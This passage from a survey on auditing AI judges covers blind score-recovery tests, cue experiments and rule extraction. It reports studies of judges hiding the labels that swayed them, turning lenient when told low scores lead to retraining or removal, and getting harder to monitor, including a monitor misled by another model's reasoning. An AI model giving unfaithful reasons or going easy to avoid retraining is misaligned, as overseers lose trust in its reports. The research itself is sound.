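4. Have the grader infer the score.
5. Compare the inferred score with the actual one.

The grader shouldn't see the judged text because it might then score the text itself. A match would only show that two judges agree.

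Zhang and colleagues ran a similar audit that was not blind. Their auditor, another language model, saw the response, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and decided whether the critique supported the verdict. It had to reject critiques too vague to justify any verdict. But an auditor that sees the verdict will probably be too generous, because a lukewarm critique can seem to support a 5 or a 7, depending on which number the auditor has just read. In this audit, true-or-false verdicts matched their critiques more often than 0–10 scores did in seven of eight settings. Judging all the criteria in one call made the smaller judge much less consistent.

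The blind test needs three controls. One is to remove anything in the rationale that reveals the score, such as "this deserves a 2" or a label copied from the scoring scale. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), GPT-5.1 called a draft patent document slightly above medium quality and gave it about 3.2 on a scale where 2 meant poor and 5 meant adequate. The rationale included the number, so a grader reading all of it would report a perfect match. Without the number, the grader would probably infer a 5 or 6. A 3.2 would fit the description well on a five-point scale, so GPT-5.1 may have used the wrong scale.

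What counts as a leak is hard to define, because a comment like "the premises are not enough" is both a reason and a verdict. Auditors can run the test twice, first removing only numbers and labels, then also removing summary verdicts. If the grader can no longer infer the scores in the second run, the specific observations about the text had little to do with the scores.

As another control, the auditor pairs each score with the rationale for a different item and counts how often the score inferred from that rationale still matches. This baseline shows how much agreement arises only because some scores are common.

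The last control is to report errors at each score level, since a judge may explain its high scores well and its low scores badly.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a judge scores 100 arguments for sufficiency from 1 to 3, and a grader infers each score from the judge's rationale.

| Actual score | Inferred 1 | Inferred 2 | Inferred 3 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 items) | 8 | 12 | 0 | 40% |
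| 2 (60 items) | 3 | 54 | 3 | 90% |
| 3 (20 items) | 0 | 2 | 18 | 90% |

The grader recovers 80 of the 100 scores. It inferred a 1 for 11 items, a 2 for 68 and a 3 for 21, so randomly mismatched rationales would give a match rate of about

$$0.20 \times 0.11 + 0.60 \times 0.68 + 0.20 \times 0.21 \approx 0.47$$

The rationales therefore contain information about the scores, but less than one might infer from the 80% figure alone. Correcting for the 47% baseline in the same way as kappa gives (0.80 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.62.

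The breakdown shows that when the judge gives a 1, the grader usually infers a 2 from the rationale. Either the judge describes serious faults too gently or the grader tends to avoid the lowest score. The auditor can find out which by giving the grader rationales that people wrote to justify a 1.

A score can follow from its stated reasons even when those reasons are vague. For example, "The argument is weak and unconvincing" clearly supports a low score but doesn't tell the writer what to fix. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) grades the specificity of rationales separately. Its grader is told which of two answers is better and passes a rationale only if it identifies a substantive difference, such as a factual error in the worse answer. Generic remarks that one answer is "more complete" fail.

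### Comparing the verdict with the partial scores

Some judges score each criterion and then give an overall verdict. An auditor can check whether that verdict follows from the criterion scores without reading any rationales.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this property schematic adherence. For each judgment *i*, they try to predict the overall verdict *o* from the criterion scores *f*:

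$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Each β is the weight that best fits the judge's verdicts, and ε is the part of the verdict that the weighted scores don't predict. The share of the variation in verdicts that the criterion scores explain is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where *ô* is the predicted verdict and *ō* the average verdict. The rest, 1 − *R*², is the unexplained variance. Feuer and colleagues also fit a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a less simple way, and use whichever version explains more.

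They tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, which has 500 difficult user queries. Each judge compared each model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. All six ratings used a five-step scale from "much worse" to "much better".

| Judge | *R*², weighted sum | *R*², flexible version | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
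| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87–91% |

For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the criterion scores give almost no information about the verdict. These models are old, so the figures are better evidence that the problem can be severe than of how current judges behave.

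The test has to use individual judgments. When Feuer and colleagues used the benchmark's final model ratings instead, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. They attribute this to the rating method, which they say hides uncertainty, but averaging over hundreds of questions would also remove much of the noise.

A high *R*² doesn't prove that the score follows from the stated reasons. A judge that always preferred the answer it had rated worse on every criterion could get an *R*² of 1, with negative weights. Auditors should therefore check the weights as well as the fit.

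### May a verdict use more than the listed criteria?

Feuer and colleagues treat unexplained variance as a failure to follow the rubric. One could object that an overall verdict should reflect more than the scores on individual criteria. An answer to a bereaved user might be correct, complete, safe, concise and well written but still cold, and a good judge might mark it down for that.

The objection is fair in general, but it doesn't apply to this experiment, because the prompt instructed the judges to use only the five criteria.

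A better defence is that the same prompt told the judges to decide how much each criterion should count for each task. Correctness might matter most when the task is a question about tax law, and style might matter most when it is a request for a poem. The regression uses one set of weights for all questions, so it treats these differences in weighting as unexplained variation.

The effect can be large. A judge might base its verdict only on correctness for half the questions and only on style for the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, *R*² is only 0.5, even though every verdict follows exactly from a criterion score. A judge that ignored the instruction and always took a plain average of the two scores would have an *R*² of 1.

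But task-specific weights probably can't explain the worst results. Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If the two scores in the example were that closely related, *R*² would rise to about 0.97, because it hardly matters which of two nearly identical scores the judge uses. This assumes the correlations hold for individual judgments. If they hold only for the models' overall rankings, the weights could still matter a lot.

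Technical failures also contribute. When the software couldn't extract a score from the judge's output, it recorded a tie. This happened to about 13% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores in the standard setting, far too few to explain 90% of the variance. GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate was 33% on one criterion and almost zero on some others.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) calls the unexplained variance "implicit bias", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It also reports the square root of 1 − *R*² as a fraction of the variance, so GPT-4o-mini's unexplained variance appears as 51% instead of 26%.

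An auditor can settle much of this question by reading the rationales for the verdicts that the regression predicts worst. If a rationale includes coldness as a reason for marking an answer down, the verdict follows from the stated reasons, even though it doesn't follow from the criterion scores. The judge may still have broken its instructions, which would be a failure of instructional alignment rather than faithfulness alignment. If nothing in the rationale explains the verdict, faithfulness alignment has failed.

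### When all the criteria move together

Feuer and colleagues call the near-identical criterion scores "factor collapse", meaning that five supposedly separate scores behave like one general impression. This also undermines the regression, because a verdict based on that impression will fit the criterion scores well even if the judge did not apply the criteria.

Some of this correlation is legitimate. The models in that comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. An answer that makes no sense deserves low marks for correctness, completeness and style.

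*LLM Judges as Raters* measures the halo effect as the correlation that remains between a rater's scores on different criteria after a statistical model accounts for essay quality and rater strictness. The planned comparison of 12 LLM judges with trained humans, across different essay sets, suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as the humans. A later check on matching essays and criteria reversed this result, since no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the judges' halo by half. Collapse is therefore a reason to distrust a judge's individual criterion scores, but it is not evidence that human scores would be less correlated.

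### Detailed critiques of surface features

Song and colleagues claim that judges often write sophisticated critiques but base their scores on formatting, fluency and a confident tone, a pattern they call the Evaluation Illusion. In their study, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 made a total of 105,600 evaluations of texts by 32 models on 100 writing tasks at 11 temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

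The main example is an investor pitch for a Chinese tutoring company. Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3, praising its format, professional tone and confident growth figures. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

The researchers then had each judge recall relevant expert knowledge, list its own likely biases and write a rubric for the task before scoring. Claude now gave the pitch 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. Claude and GPT-5.1 both criticized the pitch for neglecting regulation and using inconsistent figures.

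Agreement between the judges also fell, from an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's texts and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement came mostly from shared attention to surface features.

The pitch is a convincing example, but the drop in agreement is weak evidence for the general claim. Each judge wrote its own rubric, so the judges may have disagreed because they were measuring different things. The paper's follow-up supports this explanation. Agreement averaged about 0.24 with fully independent rubrics, but rose to 0.54 and 0.70 when the judges shared the names of five dimensions and still wrote their own scoring criteria. The 0.70 is slightly above the level before the intervention.

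The results by subject are also hard to reconcile with an overall drop. Agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, and fell by only 0.06 in literature. Finance and politics were in between.

The study also had no human ratings, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show which scores were more accurate. The best evidence that preparation helped is a small training experiment. A model trained on the original judges' preferences began to get worse after 400 steps, while one trained on the prepared judges' preferences maintained its performance until step 1,200. The researchers call this result preliminary.

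The original critiques of the pitch would probably pass a blind test, because they praise the format and tone, and anyone reading them would infer a high score. The critiques supported the judges' scores but left out the most important fact about the business.

### Rationales written to fit a score

A judge can pass the blind test perfectly by choosing a score first and then writing a rationale to fit it. Language models are very good at this, and *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) deliberately has a model write rationales for existing essay scores. If one of those scores were wrong, a good rationale would still make it seem justified.

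Passing this check is therefore weak evidence that the judge's reasons affected its score, but failing it is much stronger evidence of a problem, because the score, the reasons or both must be misleading.

Auditors can measure how weak a pass is as evidence by giving the judge random scores and asking it to justify them. If the grader can recover the random scores from the rationales as often as the real ones, the test can't distinguish reasoning from rationalisation. If the rationales for random scores are strained or contradictory, a pass is somewhat stronger evidence that the judge reasoned its way to the score.

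### Does the order of score and reasons matter?

Results conflict on whether a judge's score and reasons match better when the score comes first or when the reasons do. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, critiques supported verdicts more often when the verdict came first. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that models' explanations did not always match their ratings when the rating came first, but consistently did when the analysis came first.

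The studies used different models and tasks, so each result may hold in its own setting. When a judge gives its score first, the rationale only has to support that score, which should be easy for a capable model to write. If the judge writes its reasons first, it has to reduce mixed remarks to one number, and that number may not follow from them.

If that is right, score-first judges will tend to do better on the blind test because they write their rationales after scoring. This also makes the result less meaningful, since those rationales can't have influenced the scores. Some developers choose this order for that reason. The judge in *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a project on mobile network security, gives four partial scores before a short rationale so that the rationale can't influence them. That may be a sensible way to get scores, but auditors should then read the rationale as a commentary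 on a decision already made.

Auditors should also test the order the judge will use in practice. The GPT-4 judge in *LLM as a Scorer* gave similar reasons but very different scores in the two orders, so it would probably fail a blind test in at least one of them.

### Editing the reasons before the score

When a judge gives its reasons before its score, an auditor can test whether the score depends on them by changing the reasons and having the judge score again. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, did this with three open-weight models that evaluated summaries and stories. Each judge listed the errors in a text, explained them, rated their severity from 1 to 5, and then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers edited the list, left everything else unchanged, and had the judge score the text again.

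Raising the severity of every error by one point changed the overall score in 13% to 34% of cases, depending on the judge and dataset. An unchanged score isn't necessarily a fault, since a small increase in severity may not justify lowering the score by a whole point, and a text with the lowest score can't go any lower.

Other results are harder to excuse. The score changed in only 19% to 71% of cases when the researchers added a maximum-severity error that covered the whole text and, according to its explanation, "completely compromises the quality of this text". Deleting errors lowered the score, usually in 1% to 3% of cases but in up to 18% for some combinations of judge and criterion. The judges also responded more to changes in how harsh the explanations sounded than to changes in the severity numbers.

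A judge that ignores the invented error may be right to do so, because it can still read the text and see that the error isn't there. Its score would then be accurate but wouldn't follow from the stated reasons. This defence is weaker when deleting faults from the list lowers the score, since a shorter list gives no reason to think worse of the text.

Developers can avoid the problem by calculating the final score instead of letting the judge choose it. Terentowicz and colleagues point to TIGERScore, which adds up the penalties for the listed errors. Its score therefore always follows from those penalties, but agrees less well with human ratings.

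## Whether the stated reasons caused the score

A rationale that passes the blind test can still be causally unfaithful. For example, a judge may prefer one of two answers because a label credits it to an expert, but praise its clarity instead. To detect this, researchers deliberately add an influence and check whether the judge reports it.

### How a cue experiment works

1. Choose pairs of answers and keep their wording and order fixed.
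2. Give each answer a label that shouldn't matter, called a cue. For example, date the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950.
3. Have the judge pick the better answer and explain its choice.
4. Swap the labels and ask again.
5. Count the pairs on which the verdict changed.
6. Among those pairs, count how often a rationale mentions the cue.

Only the labels differ between the two runs, so any change beyond random variation comes from them. Let *c* be 1 if the verdict on a pair changed and 0 if not, and let *m* be 1 if a rationale for that pair mentions the cue. For *N* pairs, the two rates are

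$$\text{Verdict shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad \text{Acknowledgment} = \frac{\sum_i c_i m_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here are invented results for 100 pairs.

| Judge's choice in the two runs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The first answer both times | 40 |
| The second answer both times | 25 |
| Whichever answer has the 2025 label | 30 |
| Whichever answer has the 1950 label | 5 |

The verdict changed on 35 pairs, so the verdict shift rate is 35%. If the judge mentions the date in 7 of those 35 pairs, the acknowledgment rate is 20%.

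Some studies report a net shift instead. This judge picked the first answer 70 times when it had the 2025 label and 45 times when it had the 1950 label, a net shift of 25 points. Random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out, so the net shift is a good estimate of the label's overall effect. But real effects can cancel out too. If the judge switched to the answer with the newer label on 20 pairs and to the one with the older label on 20 others, the net shift would be zero. Auditors should report both figures, along with how often the verdict changes when the same prompt runs twice.

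In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this experiment on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations written by Reddit users. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. Neither judge mentioned a label in any rationale.

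### Origins in chain-of-thought research

The method comes from research on chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes two influential tests from 2023. Turpin and colleagues put hints in questions to push models towards a particular answer, then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Lanham and colleagues damaged the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed, much as Terentowicz and colleagues later did with judges' lists of errors. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

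### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest cue experiment on judges. Six models judged 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The labels concerned the text's date and source, or the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the net shift on the stories for three of these labels, in percentage points, and the share of rationales that mentioned the label.

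| Judge | Recent over old | Mentioned | Human over AI | Mentioned | Educated over uneducated | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

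Claude 3 Haiku's verdict depended on the date label for at least 71 of the 100 pairs, but none of its rationales mentioned a date. These models are all old. With 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could be chance, but the larger shifts are too big to be chance.

The paper's acknowledgment rate covers all rationales, including those for pairs where the label changed nothing. A rate of zero would stay zero if only the changed pairs were counted, but the other rates are harder to interpret. Qwen3 mentioned education in 26 of its 200 rationales (13%). The label changed the result in at least 74 pairs, so Qwen3 acknowledged it in at most 35% of those.

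Some judges mentioned the labels more often when they compared explanations. Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3 in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Both also often mentioned the author's ethnicity (25% and 46%), although that label had almost no net effect on their choices. A mention is therefore poor evidence that the judge used the label. The judge may have mentioned it only to dismiss it, so an auditor has to read the rationale.

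Some of these labels are arguably relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right about facts the judge can't check. A sensible judge might take such a label into account, but its rationale should then mention it. The case for using the labels is much weaker for stories, since age doesn't make a story worse.

The prompt also required the verdict before the reason, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the judge had to reason first.

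### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

A cue can also concern the consequences of the verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 AI responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included good answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and ambiguous ones, such as a factual description of dangerous chemical reactions without safety advice. Each judge labeled every response under four system prompts, giving 18,240 judgments in total. One prompt was neutral, and the other three each stated a consequence: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

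The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest change in the main results was on ambiguous responses, where a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 labeled 33.1% of them unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% with the release prompt, a drop of 9.8 percentage points. The release prompt promised a reward for high scores, which the researchers had expected to make judges stricter. The largest drop from a warning about low scores was 7.1 points, when the stated consequence was retraining.

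The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points on two safety datasets, depending on the judge and the prompt, but averaging the detailed results in their appendix gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points. DeepSeek-R1's 9.8-point drop occurred on one dataset. On the other, the same prompt made it 2.4 points stricter on ambiguous responses. On a third dataset, of ordinary chatbot questions, DeepSeek-V3 became up to 11.3 points stricter towards refusals. The paper doesn't report how much verdicts varied between repeated runs of the neutral prompt, which matters most for DeepSeek-R1 because its settings included some randomness. The judges do seem to tend towards leniency, but the effect is uneven and usually slight.

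The paper's most striking claim is that the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 judgments contains no acknowledgment of the consequences. This rests on a search for keywords that included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Those words should turn up by accident somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of exactly zero may mean that the search wasn't working. The researchers could check this by planting a few acknowledgments in the reasoning and seeing whether the search finds them.

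### A causal test of verdicts and explanations

A cue can change a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, therefore test both. Let *X* be the texts, *C* the cue, *r* the verdict, *e* the explanation and φ any measurable property of the explanation. A judge is *cue-invariant* if

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

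In words, if the texts stay the same, changing the cue changes neither the verdicts nor the explanations. The framework is causal because the researchers set the cue themselves. In ordinary data, texts by experts may be better, so a preference for them wouldn't show that the judge relied on the label.

Five small open-weight models compared pairs of summaries in five conditions: without labels, with true labels, with swapped labels, with a credible but meaningless badge, and with swapped labels followed by the true ones. The labels attributed each summary to an LLM or to older summarisation software. In most pairs, both summaries were actually paraphrases by the same LLM, so the models had no good reason to prefer either one.

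The researchers also compared three ways of prompting the judge. One asked for a direct verdict, and another told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Their own method, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving scores or a verdict.
2. The notes are now locked, and the judge scores each summary using only what they contain.
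3. The scores add up to a verdict, and the justification must refer to the notes.

Proof-Before-Preference made verdicts much more stable. When the judges were told that the labels had been wrong, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with the direct prompt, 76% to 82% with the criteria prompt and 5% to 22% with locked notes. Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text, which moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards that summary with the direct prompt, 9% to 14% with the criteria prompt and at most 2% with locked notes.

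The criteria prompt did worst on padding, but this is weak evidence against structured reasoning. The version printed in the paper puts the verdict before a short explanation, whereas structural rationale prompting, the method Chen, Yu and Flek tested, requires the justification first.

Ties may also explain some of the stability of locked notes. Without labels, judges using locked notes called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie, while judges with the direct prompt almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but a judge that calls nearly everything a tie is also hard to sway, so the method needs a test on summaries that differ in quality.

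The results for the labels themselves are confusing. With true labels and the direct prompt, all the movement in verdicts went towards the summary the label favored, but with swapped labels almost none did. A judge that follows labels should follow them in both conditions when the texts are paraphrases. The measure is a ratio of movements, so even a tiny shift can produce the maximum value of 1 if it all goes one way.

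The measure of changes in explanations also has a problem. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the old and new explanations when swapped labels left the verdict unchanged. They define distance as (1 − cos) / 2, where cos measures the similarity of two texts from −1 to 1. Those distances imply a similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which is very unlikely for two comments on the same pair of summaries. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Tapwal and colleagues describe their measures as relative diagnostics, and cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

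### Does the cue only break ties?

One could object that a cue affects the verdict only when two answers are about equally good. The judge must then choose one, and choosing the newer answer is no worse than choosing at random. On this view, we learn little from cue experiments about the verdicts that matter.

A simple model helps here. Suppose the judge's impression of the first answer exceeds its impression of the second by *g*, and a favorable label adds *b* to whichever answer has it. With the label on the first answer, the judge picks that answer if *g* + *b* > 0. With the label on the second, it picks the first answer if *g* − *b* > 0. The verdict therefore changes when

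$$|g| < b$$

Any cue first changes the judge's verdict on the pairs that are closest in quality. Calling a cue a "tie-breaker" means its *b* is small, so the objection is a claim about how large a difference in quality the cue can outweigh.

The evidence for this objection is mixed. Tapwal and colleagues deliberately used near-ties, and the largest shifts in Gupta and colleagues' main results were on ambiguous responses, which fits the objection. But the largest shifts found by Marioriyad and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it. Qwen3's choice of story depended on the author's education in at least 74 of 100 pairs, even though the stories in each pair were supposed to differ in literary quality. If the label only broke ties, Qwen3 was close to indifferent between the stories in about three-quarters of the pairs, which would be an equally good reason not to use it as a judge.

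To measure this directly, an auditor can first have the judge compare each pair 20 times without labels, in both orders, with enough randomness for its choices to vary. If adding labels changes verdicts only on pairs where those choices were evenly split, the labels are tie-breakers. If labels reverse a choice the judge made all 20 times, they can outweigh a clear preference. The auditor should also let the judge declare a tie.

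A factor that only decides near-ties can still do harm if it always works in the same direction. Suppose two models each clearly win 40 of 100 comparisons, and the other 20 are near-ties. Splitting the near-ties evenly gives 50 to 50. Awarding them all to the model with the better label gives 60 to 40, which would look like a real difference on a leaderboard.

A rationale can be misleading even when the two answers are tied. An honest one would be "the answers are about equal, and I chose the newer one", but the rationales in *The Silent Judge* credited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness. Someone who relied on that feedback would try to fix a difference that might not exist.

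### Incomplete reasons and false reasons

Leaving out a cue doesn't necessarily make a rationale false. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any short explanation of a model's computation has to omit something, and that tests that check whether an explanation mentions a cue misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed to mention a decisive hint passed another test of faithfulness.

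They also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. If a model writes *n* explanations after following a hint, and *c* of them mention it, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one mention is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model reached almost 0.9 with 16 attempts. Two other models stayed below 0.5, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting.

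This offers limited reassurance to someone auditing a judge, because users normally see only one explanation per score. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will mention it (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), but any one explanation would have an 87% chance of leaving it out.

The stronger part of the argument is that a cue may affect the verdict through the stated reasons. A judge that sees an answer labelled "1950" might look harder for faults in it, write down the ones it finds, and choose the other answer because of them. The stated reasons would then have caused the verdict, even though the label caused the reasons. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can partly work this way even when the explanation doesn't mention them.

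An auditor can look for this in a judge that gives its reasons before its verdict. The auditor takes the reasons the judge wrote with one set of labels, puts them into the prompt with the labels swapped, and asks only for the verdict. If the verdict follows the reasons, they have some effect on it. If it follows the labels, the reasons have little effect. Either way, someone reading the reasons wouldn't know that the label mattered.

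Newer judges may depend even less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported in December that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's article on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A judge with that ability could easily reach a score before writing anything, so putting the rationale first no longer guarantees that the score depended on it.

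### From labelled items to ordinary ones

A cue experiment works because the researchers know one cause of the verdict in advance, which nobody does for an ordinary item. If a judge's rationale doesn't mention a date label that affected its verdict, this shows that its rationales can omit an influence, but its rationale for an essay without a label might still be quite accurate.

Passing a cue experiment can also mislead, because it rules out unreported influence only from the cues tested. A judge that ignores author labels may still reward length, and a judge that mentions a date in its rationale may omit the effect of a confident tone. Even on the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, something else missing from the rationale may have decided it.

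Cues that occur in the judge's normal work are more informative than artificial labels. Labels such as author names are easy to remove from a prompt, and a judge that never sees them can't be swayed by them directly, but length, tone and formatting are part of the text. Tapwal and colleagues' padding test comes closer to measuring the effect of such cues, as does a test that rewrites one text in a more assertive tone. An auditor can then estimate how often the cue occurs in real items and how often it changes the verdict on those items. If one text in five contains obvious padding, and padding changes 10% of verdicts on those texts, it changes about 2% of all verdicts.

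A few clear cases from a cue experiment can still be enough to refute the claim that a judge's rationales always report what influenced it. But the experiment can't show whether the reasons given for a particular student's mark were the real ones.

### Predicting the judge instead of asking it

An auditor can also ignore the judge's own explanations and look for rules that predict its decisions. Besides being more complete, this avoids the risk of being misled by a model's account of itself. Exame describes a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked GPT-6 Astra for violations. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases or explain the difference, but a plausible story can apparently make a bad action look acceptable.

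Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, built two algorithms that find such rules. The first, CLoVE, explains one verdict at a time:

1. A separate language model suggests concepts that would support each possible verdict.
2. LIME, a standard tool for estimating how much each word affected a model's output, lists the words that mattered most.
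3. Another language model discards any concept that those words don't support.

One example is a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, which a safety judge wrongly called harmful. According to CLoVE, the judge called it harmful *because* of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context. The *despite* clause shows people using the judge which exception the criteria may need.

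The second algorithm, GloVE, combines many such explanations into general rules. It groups similar concepts, proposes a common name for each group, and uses a separate fact-checking tool to test whether the original concepts fit under that name. An auditor can then apply the rules to a new text and check whether they predict the judge's verdict. The share of correct predictions is the rules' *fidelity*:

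$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\text{judge}(x_i) = \text{rules}(x_i)]$$

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on two safety judges, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, with seven datasets. Fidelity ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 for Granite Guardian and from 0.57 to 0.97 for Llama Guard. The highest figures are not very informative because they come from collections of harmful requests, such as HarmBench, where a rule that always predicts "harmful" would also do well. On two datasets that mix harmful and harmless texts, Llama Guard's fidelity was only 0.57 and 0.60, which is poor when there are only two possible verdicts.

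The rules didn't clearly help people either. Eighteen employees of the researchers' organisation saw either GloVE's rules or those of an older method based on single words, then predicted a judge's verdicts on ten prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with the older method, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody made predictions without rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped.

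A rule can predict scores well without describing their cause. If weak arguments in a dataset tend to be short, "low score if short" could predict a judge's scores even if length has no effect on them. LIME reduces this risk by testing the effect of removing words, but the concepts are still a language model's guesses, and a cause missing from those guesses can't become a rule. A rule is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. If it has no counterpart in the rubric, the auditor can test it, in this example by lengthening or shortening some arguments without changing their quality and checking whether the scores change.

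## Whether the judge's reasons match human reasons

Suppose human raters give the argument for free buses a 1 for sufficiency because one neighbour's plans aren't evidence about the rest of the city. A judge also gives it a 1, but because the argument leaves out cost. The judge has applied the right criterion and its reason supports its score, but it has missed the flaw behind the raters' score. A writer who followed the judge's feedback would add a cost estimate, but the argument would still rest on one neighbour.

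Rationale agreement is the overlap between a judge's reasons and the reasons human raters gave for the same item. Measuring it requires knowing why people chose their scores, which most datasets don't record. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) includes these reasons for 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. Annotators gave a preference and a written reason on each of five criteria, and 12 LLM judges then compared the same pairs.

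In a blind test on a sample of the judges' rationales, readers could recover the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales where that verdict differed from the human one, so most of these verdicts would pass a check of faithfulness alignment. But those rationales covered only 21% to 23% of the human reasoning, compared with 36% to 39% when the verdicts matched. These coverage figures come from a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, and nobody checked them against human judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales implied its own verdict 87% of the time, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4, but Claude's covered slightly more of the human reasoning.

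### How MetaJudge compares reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed comparison called MetaJudge. It starts from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their preferences.

1. GPT-5 splits the human explanations for a pair into atomic reasons, each making one specific point. It discards vague remarks, merges duplicates and drops points on which the experts contradict each other.
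2. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. In the evaluation, every judge gives the same number of reasons, such as five.
3. Another model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that only touches on the human point gets 0.25, and a vague one gets 0.
4. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason. Otherwise a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" could match several points at once.

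If *s* is the score for matching human reason *i* with judge reason *j*, and π is a set of one-to-one matches, the total for one item and the Rationale Consistency over *N* items are

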